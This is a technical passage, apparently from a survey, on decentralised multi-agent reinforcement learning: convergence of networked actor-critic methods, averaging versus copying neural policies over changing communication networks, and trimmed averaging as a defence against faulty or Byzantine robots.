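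The exponent comes from balancing three errors. With an actor step of $T^{-a}$ and a critic step of $T^{-b}$, slow progress of the policies contributes $T^{-(1-a)}$, noise in the critics contributes $T^{-b}$, and the critics' lag behind the changing policies contributes $T^{-2(a-b)}$. Choosing $a=3/5$ and $b=2/5$ makes all three equal to $T^{-2/5}$. The average squared disagreement between the shared parts falls faster, like $1/T$. The window length $B$ affects only the constants.

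More steps don't reduce the remaining two errors. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ occurs when the features can't represent the value function or the team's reward. The error $\varepsilon_{\text{sp}}$ occurs because the discounted policy gradient gives more weight to states that the team reaches early, while the algorithm draws states from the long-run distribution. Drawing a second sample with this early weighting for the policy step removes $\varepsilon_{\text{sp}}$.

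The average gradient $\bar g^s$ can be small even when the team could score higher with private policies. Suppose the team scores one point if robot 1 goes left and another if robot 2 goes right. If both robots go left with the same probability $p$, the expected score is $p+(1-p)=1$ for every $p$. Raising $p$ for robot 1 alone would increase the score, as would lowering it for robot 2 alone, so their gradients cancel and every $p$ is a solution under the theorem. With private policies, robot 1 could always go left and robot 2 always right, which would score 2.

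The theorem also holds when the whole policy is private. This case covers the alternating shuttle, which the 2018 theorem on shared critics does not. It also provides a finite-time guarantee for linear critics with private policies, although it assumes projections and independent samples. The rate is the same with and without sharing, so the theorem gives no reason to share policies.

### When one policy suits several agents

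Agents share policy parameters mainly to reduce noise. If ten robots learn the same skill and the errors in their gradient estimates are independent, the average of the ten estimates has about a third of the error of a single estimate. In Coordinated Actor-Critic the gain is probably smaller, because all agents observe the same transitions and so have part of their error in common. *Networked Agents in the Dark* describes a class of tasks, homogeneous Markov games, in which agents lose nothing by averaging their policies.

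Averaging hurts robots that need different roles, like the two that had to choose different shelves. As a compromise, robots with neural network policies can share only the early layers, which can learn to recognise shelves and other robots, a skill useful in every role. Each robot then keeps a private output layer for choosing its actions.

Zeng and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In the first, a game with a single state, each agent picks a number from 0 to 7 and receives

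$$r_i=(a_i-3.5)^2+\big(\text{number of other agents that chose } a_i\big)+\text{noise}.$$

The best outcomes are for all agents to choose 0 or all to choose 7. The agents could all communicate with one another, but only at every fifth step. Over 10 runs, Coordinated Actor-Critic learned faster than independent agents and two methods with private policies, and was more likely to reach one of the best outcomes.

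This game favours sharing because it rewards agents for acting alike, but it also has traps that sharing doesn't remove. If ten agents all choose 3, one that switches to 0 gains 12 points from the first term but breaks nine matches, which loses the team 18 points. Agents with identical policies and exact gradients would follow the same path whether or not they averaged, so sharing can only help by evening out noise and differences in starting policies.

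In the second task, pursuers on a 15×15 grid with obstacles had to catch evaders, and a catch required two pursuers to arrive at the same time. Each pursuer's policy network had two shared convolutional layers and a private output layer for its five possible moves. All pursuers averaged the parameters of their shared layers at every twentieth step and did not communicate between these steps. Their learning was more stable than with the two private-policy methods.

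Neither experiment compares partial with full sharing. The networks are also an easy case of joint connectivity because all agents meet at the same time, which Zeng and colleagues point out is how federated learning works. On the shuttle, a policy would instead spread through a series of pairwise meetings while the robots kept learning.

### Two good policies with a bad average

Suppose a robot's policy is a single steering angle, and it must turn at least 20 degrees left or right to avoid an obstacle. One robot has learned to turn 30 degrees left and another 30 degrees right, so both avoid it. If they average their parameters, both get an angle of zero and hit the obstacle. Adding a third robot that has learned to turn 30 degrees right moves the average only to 10 degrees right, so all three would still hit it.

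Averaging fails differently when policies choose between "left" and "right" with some probability. If the two robots have equally strong but opposite preferences, the averaged policy chooses each direction with equal probability. That works if the robot chooses once, but if it chooses again at every step, it will zigzag towards the obstacle.

Averaging can also go wrong when two robots behave in exactly the same way. Take a network with two hidden units,

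$$f(x)=u_1\max(0,w_1x)+u_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

| Network | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | $f(x)=x$ |
| B (units swapped) | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | $f(x)=x$ |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $f(x)=0$ |

A and B each have one unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs, but in opposite order, so averaging the networks equally sets all four weights to zero. Giving B a smaller weight reduces the damage but does not prevent it. With weight $a$ on B and $1-a$ on A, the averaged network outputs $(1-2a)^2x$, so even a weight of 0.1 on B removes 36% of the output.

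Larger networks have far more equivalent arrangements. The units in a hidden layer of 24 can be ordered in about $6\times10^{23}$ ways. *Model Merging* (2026) describes this freedom to reorder units as a primary obstacle to averaging independently trained networks.

One remedy is to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) gives three algorithms for this. With them, large image classifiers could be averaged in any proportion without losing performance, but narrow networks remained difficult. Even after matching, the hidden units of an averaged network can respond less and less to the input in deeper layers. *REPAIR* (2022) corrects this by rescaling them.

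Matching a team's networks in pairs also doesn't ensure that three or more of them can be averaged together, as *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) finds that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without any reordering, but small robots are likely to run small networks, which are harder to average.

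### Starting together and meeting often

If all agents start with the same weights, each hidden unit starts with the same job in every network. Averaging often keeps it that way. Let $f(\theta)$ be a network's output for some input, and suppose its second derivatives with respect to the parameters are at most $L$ in size. Then

$$\Big|f(\bar\theta)-\frac1N\sum_i f(\theta_i)\Big|\;\le\;\frac{L}{2N}\sum_i\|\theta_i-\bar\theta\|^2.$$

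The first-order differences cancel because the deviations of the agents' parameters from their average sum to zero. The bound on the remaining error is proportional to the squared disagreement, so it quadruples if the parameters drift twice as far apart between communications.

A two-parameter policy from *Train Together or Merge Later?* (2026) shows that averaging parameters can change the action even when the robots agree on it, and that the error is much smaller when their parameters are close. The action is $d\,h\,z$, where $z$ is the input, $h$ a hidden coefficient and $d$ an output coefficient. Suppose one robot has $d=h=1$ and another has $d=2$ and $h=1/2$. Both choose the action $z$, but the averages $d=1.5$ and $h=0.75$ give $1.125z$, an error of 12.5%. If the second robot's parameters differed from the first's by about 1%, with $d=1.01$ and $h=1/1.01$, the error would be about 0.0025%.

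The error disappears if both robots have the same output coefficient. In the pursuit task, Coordinated Actor-Critic instead shares the hidden layers and keeps the output layers private. If the first two robots averaged only $h$, their actions would be $0.75z$ and $1.5z$, a larger error than if they averaged everything. Private output layers therefore need time to adapt to the shared hidden layers, and frequent averaging keeps each adjustment small.

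The bound compares the averaged policy with the average action, so it is not useful if the average action would itself cause a crash. A common starting point can help here too, because robots that keep averaging from the beginning tend to settle on the same side of the obstacle.

Evidence on averaging models that have trained apart for a long time comes mainly from language models. Models fine-tuned from a common starting point are much easier to average than independently trained ones, according to the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). The loss barrier between two models is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights minus the average loss at its ends. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) finds that this barrier grows the longer the models train apart. In models trained with LoRA, which learns only a small, restricted correction to the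 original weights, the barrier stayed below 0.35 even at five times the baseline duration. For robots, *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) reports good results in real and simulated tasks from averaging a pretrained policy with its fine-tuned version.

These results suggest that robots with a common pretrained policy could be out of contact for quite a while and still average their parameters safely, especially if they train only a small part of the policy. But low loss on a fixed dataset doesn't guarantee high reward, because a policy's mistakes also change which states the robot reaches next. After a long separation, reordering hidden units can align networks whose units are in a different order, but it can't reconcile a policy that turns left with one that turns right in the same state. In that case, it would be better for both robots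 to use one of the two policies.

### Moving agents that average neural policies

*Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested policy averaging on a network that changes as agents move. Each agent has to reach a goal on a 10×10 grid with obstacles. It has its own actor and critic networks and moves the weights of both a fraction of the way towards the average of its peers' weights. The table shows the average number of steps in successful episodes for a team in which agents 1 and 2 share a goal and agent 3 has a different one.

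| Agents average with | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 243 | 178 | 166 |
| Everyone, at any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 |
| Everyone in range | 219 | 174 | 171 |
| Agents with the same goal, at any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 |
| Agents with the same goal, in range | 171 | 136 | 166 |

Agents took a mean of 205 steps each when they averaged parameters with everyone, compared with 196 when they learned alone. Averaging only with agents that had the same goal reduced the mean to 131 steps when agents could average at any distance, and to 158 when they had to be within range. Each agent trains only on its own goal, so its weights contain nothing useful about the other goal, even though the policy network takes the goal as an input and could in principle serve all three agents.

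The evidence is fairly weak because the step counts vary by 81 to 114 around these averages and exclude failed episodes. Du and colleagues rank same-goal averaging within range as the best method overall, although the version without a range limit needed fewer steps. When a fourth agent joined agent 3's goal, averaging within range still helped the first pair, but the second pair slowed from 166 to 176 steps and from 87 to 101.

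Agents can also avoid the problem of nonlinear networks by averaging values computed from the networks' outputs. In *Networked Agents in the Dark*, agents with neural critics average their value targets, $r_i+\gamma V(o_i')$, where $o_i'$ is agent $i$'s next observation. They average between episodes, over a communication network with a fixed number of links drawn at random each round. The method outperformed earlier decentralised methods on benchmark tasks.

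*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses averaging for language-model policies trained peer-to-peer on human preferences between pairs of answers. It notes that disagreement between the models feeds back through the nonlinear loss, which complicates the proof. The analysis assumes a fixed communication graph, so it doesn't cover changing links.

### Sending policies without averaging them together

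Agents can also send policy parameters so that others can take them into account. Aydin and Eksin (2024), in *Almost Sure Convergence of Networked Policy Gradient over Time-Varying Networks*, study this in Markov potential games. In such a game each agent has its own reward and its own value function $V_i$, but there is a common function $\Phi$, the potential, such that

$$V_i^{\hat\pi}(s)-V_i^{\pi}(s)=\Phi^{\hat\pi}(s)-\Phi^{\pi}(s)$$

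whenever the joint policies $\hat\pi$ and $\pi$ differ only in agent $i$'s policy. An agent that improves its own value by changing its policy therefore raises the potential by the same amount. Games in which all agents have the same reward are a special case, as *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* (2022) notes.

The potential can differ from the team's total reward. Suppose two robots each earn 1 point if they choose different shelves, and robot 1 earns another 3 points if robot 2 goes left. Robot 1 can't influence those 3 points, so the potential can leave them out and equal 1 when the robots choose different shelves and 0 otherwise. Both ways of splitting up maximise this potential, but the team earns 5 points if robot 2 goes left and only 2 if it goes right.

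In the method of Aydin and Eksin, each agent's policy may depend on the parameters of all the others. Agent $i$ therefore keeps an estimate $\hat\theta^i_j$ of every other agent's parameters and averages these estimates with those of its neighbours. Agent $j$ always uses its true parameters instead of an estimate. For each $j$, this is the earlier case of a group with a leader that ignores everyone else, so row-stochastic weights are enough for all estimates of agent $j$'s parameters to follow agent $j$.

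The links that recur forever must connect the team, and each of them must appear in every window of some fixed length. This condition is slightly stronger than uniform joint connectivity, which allows different links to connect the team in different windows. With learning steps of $t^{-\beta}$, where $\beta$ is between 1/2 and 1, the expected error of the estimates also falls like $t^{-\beta}$.

To estimate a gradient without critics, the agents play for a random number of steps to select a state and action, then play a second episode of random length and add up its rewards. The second episode is still running after $k$ steps with probability $\gamma^{k/2}$, and the agents multiply the reward at step $k$ by another $\gamma^{k/2}$, so on average each reward gets its correct discount $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma=0.95$, one estimate takes about 58 steps on average.

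The main theorem concerns almost sure convergence to a stationary point of the potential, where its gradient is zero. "Almost sure" means with probability one over the randomness in actions, transitions and episode lengths. The theorem doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and different runs may approach different points. The proof shows that the gradient goes to zero, but the theorem as printed also includes convergence of the parameters, which isn't always true. Suppose an agent earns 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and goes left with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient is positive for every finite $\theta$, so it can approach zero only if $\theta$ grows without bound.

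A stationary point also isn't necessarily a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Aydin and Eksin allow infinitely many states and actions, where the two can differ. They also prove that if $\beta=1/2$, the expected squared gradient falls below $\epsilon$ at least once within about $1/\epsilon^2$ updates, but their almost sure result excludes that value of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.6$, the number of updates grows like $\epsilon^{-2.5}$.

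In the experiment, vendors choose when to supply a product. They all lose reward if total supply doesn't match demand or if unsold stock builds up. Each vendor lowers its preference for a time slot that others strongly prefer, so exchanging parameters helps the vendors choose different slots. Over 100 runs of 2,000 updates, these policies earned more than independent ones and came close to the best possible reward. Networks that were connected only over five-step windows did almost as well as a complete network, which had a slight lead for about the first 400 updates.

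All vendors had the same reward, so the experiment doesn't test agents with different interests. Message size also grows with the square of the number of vendors, because each vendor has two parameters for each of $N$ time slots and must pass on estimates for all $N$ vendors. A message contains 200 numbers for ten vendors and 20,000 for a hundred.

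## Copying whole policies between moving agents

Robots can avoid the problems of averaging parameters by copying whole policies from one another. Benjamin and Abate use copying in large populations of moving agents, whose links depend on their positions. A good policy can spread this way even if the network is never connected at any one moment, but on some changing networks the spread takes longer than Benjamin and Abate claim.

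### Learning in a crowd

A mean-field game models a very large number of identical agents. An agent's reward and next state depend on its own state, its own action, and the mean field, which is the share of the population in each state. A robot in an aisle, for example, is affected by how crowded the aisle is but not by which robots are there. Learners therefore don't need to consider joint actions, whose number grows exponentially with the population.

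The solution is an equilibrium, which consists of a policy $\pi^*$ and a population distribution $\mu^*$. No policy earns a single agent more than $\pi^*$ when the population is distributed as $\mu^*$, and if every agent follows $\pi^*$, the distribution stays at $\mu^*$. The theory treats the population as infinite. If $N$ agents all follow $\pi^*$, each can gain at most $O(1/\sqrt N)$ by changing its policy alone.

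Each agent maximises its own reward, so these games are not strictly cooperative. Benjamin and Abate focus on coordination games, where agents earn more by acting like the others and so have a reason to share what they learn. Because the agents are identical and choose actions based only on their own state, any agent can use another's policy without changes.

### Learn, score, copy

The population learns during one continuous run, without resets. Each iteration works as follows:

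1. Each agent follows its current policy and estimates a Q-function $q$ from its own rewards.
2. In every state $s$, it chooses new action probabilities $u$ that maximise
$$\sum_a u_a\,q(s,a)\;+\;h(u)\;-\;\frac{\|\pi(s)-u\|^2}{2\eta}.$$
The first term favours actions with high estimated value, the second rewards randomness, and the third penalises large changes from the old policy $\pi$.
3. It attaches a score $\sigma_i$ to the new policy.
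4. It broadcasts the policy and the score to all agents within its radius. Each receiver chooses among its own policy and those it has received, and picks agent $j$'s with probability proportional to $e^{\sigma_j/\tau}$. It takes over the score along with the policy.
5. All agents take a step in the environment, which may change who is in range. They then repeat steps 4 and 5 until they have completed $C$ rounds.

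The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the scores matter. Suppose two robots with scores of 10 and 9 meet. At $\tau=100$ they choose almost at random. At $\tau=1$ each picks the better policy with probability 73%, and with probability 7% both pick the worse one and the better one is lost. At $\tau=0.1$ each picks the better policy 99.995% of the time. As $\tau$ goes to zero, the rule becomes max-consensus.

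Max-consensus works better than averaging when links change, because an agent with the best policy keeps it, however often it hears from others, and passes it on unchanged. In the earlier example of three agents with one-way links, averaging never closed more than half the gap. With max-consensus on the same schedule, all three hold the best policy within ten steps, whichever agent starts with it. The courier that visits parked robots in a fixed circuit delivers the best policy to every robot within two circuits, or at most 17 steps for ten robots and 197 for a hundred. Averaging took 146 and 117,000 steps just to reduce disagreement a hundredfold.

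The drawback is that copying doesn't pool information as averaging does. It keeps one robot's policy and discards what the others have learned.

### What the theorems compare

Benjamin and Abate compare their method with independent agents and with a central learner. The central learner is simply agent 1, which learns from its own experience alone and sends its policy to everyone. The theorems bound the expected distance between an agent's policy and $\pi^*$ after $K$ iterations. Every bound has the form

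$$2L^K+\frac{\chi}{1-L}+\xi\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}L^{K-k-1}\,\mathbb E[\Delta_k],$$

where $L<1$, $\chi$ and $\xi$ are constants and $\Delta_k$ is the total distance of the agents' policies from a common reference policy. Differences between policies do harm because each agent estimates its Q-function in a population that doesn't behave as it does. With a central learner, $\Delta_k$ is zero.

- Theorem 3.5 covers agents that copy at random ($\tau\to\infty$). They keep the guarantee for independent agents, an error of $\varepsilon+O(1/\sqrt N)$, where $\varepsilon$ shrinks with more iterations.
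- Theorem 3.6 covers positive, finite temperatures and scores that have nothing to do with the quality of the policies. The bound then lies between those for central and independent learning.
- Theorem 3.7 adds a fixed, connected network with diameter $d$, the largest number of links on a shortest path between two agents, and lets $\tau$ go to zero. The fraction of the gap between the independent and central bounds that remains after $C$ rounds is then roughly
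$$f(C,d)=\begin{cases}(1-1/d)^C & \text{if } C<d,\\ 0 & \text{if } C\ge d.\end{cases}$$

With a diameter of 5, one round leaves 80% of the gap, four rounds leave 41%, and five leave nothing.

The formula for $f$ is a rule of thumb. The proof assumes that each round removes a fraction $1/d$ of the distinct policies and that $\Delta_k$ falls at the same rate. In a line of 101 robots with random scores, $d$ is 100, so one round should remove 1% of the distinct policies, but it removes about half. However, the share of pairs of robots with different policies falls by only 1.4%, so if the policies are all about equally far apart, $f$ is nearly right about the differences between them, though not for the reason the proof gives.

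None of these theorems shows a benefit from spreading good policies. The scores in Theorem 3.6 must be unrelated to quality, and copying helps only because it leaves fewer different policies in the population. Random copying does this too, because two robots that each choose at random between their two policies end up with the same policy half of the time.

An agent's position can help its policy spread even when the scores favour no policy. Suppose one robot in the middle of a room is in range of nine others, which are out of range of one another. If all ten copy at random, an average of 4.6 robots end up with the middle robot's policy, compared with 0.6 for each of the others. A policy that takes its robot to busy places can therefore spread even if it isn't any good. According to the short proof of Theorem 3.5, random exchange doesn't affect the expected outcome, but this may not be true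 if the policies influence which agents meet. The paper's definition of the network explicitly allows links to depend on positions.

### When the links change between rounds

Theorem 3.7 requires the network to stay the same during the $C$ rounds. Joint connectivity appears only in remarks. According to Remark 3.3, if the rounds are divided into windows whose union graphs are connected, the policy with the highest score reaches every agent once the number of windows equals the largest diameter of these union graphs.

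This is correct if every window has the same union graph, as with the courier. Each link on a shortest path then appears in every window, so the policy can advance at least one link per window.

The claim can fail if the union graph changes. Suppose four robots take turns in the middle of a room. The robot in the middle can exchange policies with the other three, which can't reach one another. Robot 1 has the best policy and stays at the edge. The table shows the score of the policy that each robot holds.

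| After round | Robot in the middle | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The network is a star in every round, so it is always connected and its diameter is 2. The best policy needs three rounds, although two should be enough according to the remark. The robot in the middle receives the best policy in the same round that it broadcasts its old one, and by the next round another robot has taken its place.

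The gap grows with the population. If 250 robots take turns in the middle, from lowest score to highest, the best policy reaches only one more robot each round. After two rounds, 248 different policies remain, and agreement takes 249 rounds.

If one policy has the highest score and agents always choose the highest-scoring policy they see, that policy reaches every agent within $N-1$ windows. Until then, as in the proof for averaging, each window must contain a link from an agent that has the best policy to one that doesn't. The second agent copies it, and no agent ever gives it up. The moving star shows that no smaller number of windows is enough for every network.

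This argument works for windows of any length, so under infinite joint connectivity the best policy would eventually reach everyone. But the agents have only $C$ rounds before they learn again and replace their policies. To guarantee that the best policy reaches everyone in every iteration, they need uniform joint connectivity with some window length $B$, and $C$ must be at least $(N-1)B$, unless they know more about the network.

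In Remark B.6, Benjamin and Abate propose, without proof, extending Theorem 3.7 to changing networks by replacing $d$ in the formula with the average diameter of the union graphs times the average number of rounds in a window. For the four robots this gives $2\times1=2$, so the disadvantage compared with central learning should vanish after two rounds, but one robot still has a different policy then. Using averages is also a problem because the $C$ rounds of an iteration could fall within an unusually long wait. Their three theorems don't depend on Remark B.6 or Remark 3.3, and replacing the largest diameter with $N-1$ would correct Remark 3.3.

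### Clustering and choosing a corner

The theorems require settings that would make learning impractically slow, so the experiments use a faster version of the method, to which the theorems don't apply. In this version, each agent stores 500 observed transitions per iteration in a replay buffer and trains on each of them 100 times. When Benjamin and Abate removed the buffer, none of the methods made noticeable progress in 400 iterations. The faster version also scores each agent by the discounted reward it collects during 100 steps with its new policy, so good policies are more likely to spread.

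In the main experiments, 250 agents moved on an 8×8 grid and communicated for only one round per iteration. Their broadcast radius ranged from 0.2 to 1 times the grid's diagonal. In the Cluster game, agents get a higher reward when more of them share a cell, and they have to work out where to gather. In Target agreement, they get a reward only at one of the four corners, in proportion to the share of the population there.

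| Test | Cluster | Target agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Independent agents barely learned; all radii except 0.2 matched or sometimes beat the central learner | Networked agents earned much more than independent ones |
| Each update fails with probability 1/2 | Networked agents did much better than both alternatives | They beat independent agents and for long periods learned faster than the central learner's population |
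| 200 agents join the first 50 | Networked agents matched or beat the central learner | They recovered quickly, and those with radius 1 had no setback |

Copying helps when updates fail because about half of the agents still have a new policy to pass on. With a central learner, a failed update leaves every agent with the old policy for that iteration.

The comparison with the central learner is weak evidence about central servers in general, because the learner here uses the experience of only one agent in 250, whereas the central method in the earlier work on shared critics used every agent's rewards. The networked agents' advantage comes from choosing among many policies. A server could do this too, by collecting all the policies and scores and sending out the best policy, which is what networked agents with radius 1 do at low temperature.

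The experiments also don't test joint connectivity. When the agents are spread evenly over the 8×8 grid, an interior agent has about 35 others in range even at the smallest radius, so the network is probably connected in most rounds, at least until the agents start to gather.

In Target agreement on a 16×16 grid, copying policies clearly beat independent learning only at the two largest communication radii, 0.8 and 1. Benjamin and Abate attribute this to the lower density of agents. The targets' positions may also matter. Neighbouring corners are about 0.71 diagonals apart, so groups at two corners can reach each other directly only at those two radii. With a shorter range, they could lose contact before agreeing on a corner. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same proportions hold on the smaller grid, where shorter ranges worked well.

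### Copying neural networks

A table for the 8×8 grid has 320 entries, one for each combination of cell and move, and a table for a 100×100 grid would have 50,000. *Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (Benjamin and Abate, 2024) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-function and determines the policy. Agents broadcast the neural network's parameters and copy them whole.

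In Cluster and Target agreement on the 100×100 grid, networked agents earned far more than independent agents or agents with a central learner. They converged in well under 100 iterations, while the table version had only just converged after 200 iterations on the 16×16 grid. They also did better in Disperse, a game that rewards agents for avoiding one another.

A theorem in the 2024 paper shows how copying can beat the central learner. The central learner's policy is in effect a random pick from the population's new policies, so its expected quality is average, whereas copying by score favours better policies. The theorem assumes that the scores rank the policies correctly and that all agents have the same policy after the communication rounds. On a changing network, the second assumption holds at near-zero temperature if the rounds include $N-1$ jointly connected windows. This is far more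 communication than in the main experiments, which used a single round per iteration.

The neural networks can also take the mean field as an input, but no single agent can see all of it. In the grid games, each agent estimates the mean field by counting the others in the cells it can see and exchanging counts with its neighbours. It assumes that any agents still uncounted are spread evenly over the remaining cells. In two games on a 10×10 grid, agents that used these estimates after one round of exchange did almost as well as agents that knew the true mean field.

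### Copying for a common goal

In *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control*, the agents maximise the population's average reward instead of their own. They estimate this average by exchanging their latest rewards, each labelled by agent so that none is counted twice. They train their Q-functions on the estimate but still score policies by individual reward, because the population average would give every policy the same score.

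One of the paper's theorems is that even one round of copying beats independent learning in coordination games. A third theorem extends this to anti-coordination games, but it assumes that any improvement in a policy's own quality, however small, outweighs any loss of diversity. If returns change continuously with quality, this assumption can hold only if diversity makes no difference. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why copying helped in the paper's four anti-coordination games, where diversity does matter.

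In the experiments with 500 agents on a 20×20 grid, with just one communication round, networked agents did better than the central learner's population in all four anti-coordination games at every radius, but those with radii up to 0.6 did worse in the two coordination games. With ten rounds, short-range agents nearly caught up with long-range ones in the coordination games. But their returns fell slightly in Target coverage, where agents have to spread over four corners, probably because more of them ended up with the same policy. Increasing the rounds from 10 to 50 made little difference.

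Networked agents generally had lower and more variable returns when they copied only the top-scoring policy (a temperature close to zero) than when the temperature rose gradually during training. A high score can come from luck, such as starting near a good spot. If 500 equally good policies had scores with independent, normally distributed noise, the highest score would on average be about three standard deviations too high. Some randomness in the choice keeps one lucky policy from taking over the population, but too much makes copying useless. In the 2023 Target agreement game, networked agents had no advantage over independent ones when the temperature stayed at 100.

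In another test, each link failed with probability 90%. The returns of networked agents changed little in most games. In Shape formation, where agents have to spread around a ring, returns at several communication radii were higher than without failures, and only those at the smallest radius were noticeably lower. This is still not a hard test, because the networks were so dense. If the agents are spread evenly, an agent in the interior has about 110 others within the smallest radius, so it keeps about 11 links on average. A warehouse robot that meets one other robot every few minutes would depend much more on links from different rounds.

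## Delayed messages and agents that break the rule

The actor-critic guarantees discussed so far assume that a message arrives either within the same step or not at all, and that every agent follows the algorithm. Real radios can deliver messages late. A harder problem is that a broken robot may keep sending the same estimate for hours.

### Sending errors instead of critics

Figura, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperative Actor-Critic via TD Error Aggregation*, study agents that each see only their own part of the state, their own action and their own reward. Each agent trains a private critic $V_i$ on its own reward and never averages it with anyone else's. It sends only its temporal-difference error,

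$$\delta_i=r_i+\gamma V_i(s_i')-V_i(s_i).$$

The average of all $N$ errors from one step estimates how much better the team did than expected, and each actor needs this estimate.

To collect these errors, each agent keeps a table with a row for each of the last $K$ steps and a column for each agent. At every step it enters its own error, sends the table to its neighbours and fills gaps from the tables it receives. Once a row is $K$ steps old, the agent averages the errors in it and updates its policy using that average and the gradient it stored $K$ steps earlier.

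The delay is $K=k(T_1+T_2)$, provided that at least one message gets through in every interval of length $T_1$, no message takes longer than $T_2$, and information reaches every agent in at most $k$ hops. A lost message does no lasting harm because the sender keeps repeating the same entries, but in basic push-sum it removes part of the team's total.

The proof requires only that every error reach every agent within $K$ steps. If messages arrive without delay, uniform joint connectivity ensures this with $K=(N-1)B$, as it did for copying the best policy. For ten agents and $B=5$, the policies lag 45 steps behind, and each message contains $KN=450$ numbers. On a fixed network without loops, where every message takes exactly one step and none gets lost, agents can add up errors as they relay them and send only $K$ numbers per message.

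Delays must never exceed the limit $K$. If links fail at random, as in QD-learning, some waits will exceed any $K$ we choose, and the algorithm then counts the missing errors as zero.

With shrinking learning steps, the critics converge with probability one and the policies approach a set of stationary points. The delay doesn't change these points because the policies hardly change in $K$ steps. But they are stationary points of an approximate objective, since each critic uses only part of the state, and faster communication wouldn't remove this approximation.

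The experiment has five agents on a line, each with a state and an action that are either 0 or 1. Agent 1's reward is the average of these ten numbers, which is also each agent's chance of being in state 1 next. The other agents receive no reward. In the long run, agent 1's average reward therefore equals the share of agents that choose action 1. Agents exchanged errors once per episode, so $K$ was four episodes, and the team still learned to choose 1. Independent agents didn't, nor did agents that received errors only from their immediate neighbours. If agents without a useful signal choose at random, agent 1's average reward is about 0.6 with independent agents and 0.7 with neighbour-only communication, compared with 1 when everyone cooperates. The network was fixed, so the experiment tests delays but not changing links.

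### One robot that never updates

Suppose one robot always holds and sends the value $b$, while the others keep averaging. This is the earlier case of a group with a leader that never changes its heading. Under uniform joint connectivity, each stretch of $(N-1)B$ steps multiplies the largest distance from $b$ by at most $1-\delta$, with $\delta=\eta^{(N-1)B}$ as before, so every robot ends up at $b$, whatever $b$ is. On the regular shuttle, with robot 1 stuck at 84, the values change as follows:

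| After round | Robot 1 (stuck) | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 84 | 21 | 21 |
| 2 | 84 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| 3 | 84 | 48.6 | 48.6 |
| 10 | 84 | 79.3 | 79.3 |

The distance from 84 shrinks by a quarter in each round of two steps. If all three robots were in range at every step and used Metropolis weights, it would shrink by a third per step. Better connectivity therefore spreads a faulty value faster, just as it does a sound one. Metropolis weights don't protect the average here because they preserve it only when both robots in a contact update their values.

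Learning doesn't protect the honest robots either. As their learning steps shrink, reward-based updates move them away from $b$ less and less, while averaging pulls them towards it as strongly as before.

A selfish agent can exploit this by training its critic on its own reward alone and ignoring what it receives. The other critics then follow its critic, and all the policies end up serving that agent. In *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) start from this attack on the networked actor-critic of 2018 and look for a defence against Byzantine agents, which may act in any way and send different false values to different neighbours.

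### Discarding extreme values

The defence against faulty agents is trimmed averaging. Suppose at most $H$ agents are faulty. Each honest agent compares the values it receives with its own, then discards the $H$ largest of those above it and the $H$ smallest of those below it. If fewer than $H$ values lie on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the rest with its own value. With $H=1$, a robot that holds 10 and receives 8, 12, 14 and 1,000 discards 8 and 1,000, averages 10, 12 and 14, and moves to 12.

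A false value can survive this step only if it lies within the range of the honest values. If a false value above the robot's own survives, the robot has discarded $H$ values at least as large. At most $H$ of these $H+1$ values (the survivor and the discarded ones) are false, so at least one discarded value was honest. The same argument applies to false values below the robot's own.

Trimming also discards honest values. Suppose three robots in range of one another hold 84, 0 and 0. With $H=1$, robots 2 and 3 always discard robot 1's value, while robot 1 keeps one of the zeros and moves halfway towards it. All three end up at 0. This is correct if robot 1 is broken, but if it is honest and has found a valuable shelf, they should agree on the team average of 28. The messages are the same in both cases, so no rule can be right in both. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning*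 (Lee and Panagou, 2026) cites a proof that agents generally can't compute the honest agents' average reward exactly under Byzantine attacks.

### Why trimming needs more links

Suppose ten robots meet in pairs, one pair per step, until every pair has met, and then start again. The union graph over each 45-step cycle contains every possible link. But with $H=1$, each robot receives one value at a time and discards it if it differs from its own, so no robot ever changes its value.

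A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member that hears at least $r$ agents outside its own group. With two-way links, 1-robust means connected. Trimming requires $r=2H+1$ because at least $H+1$ of the $2H+1$ outside agents are honest, and if their values all lie on the same side of the listener's own, at least one of those values remains after trimming.

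For one faulty agent, the network must therefore be 3-robust. This requires at least five agents, each receiving messages from at least three others. Joint connectivity requires much less, since a single link between two groups at some point in a window is enough.

### Trimming critics

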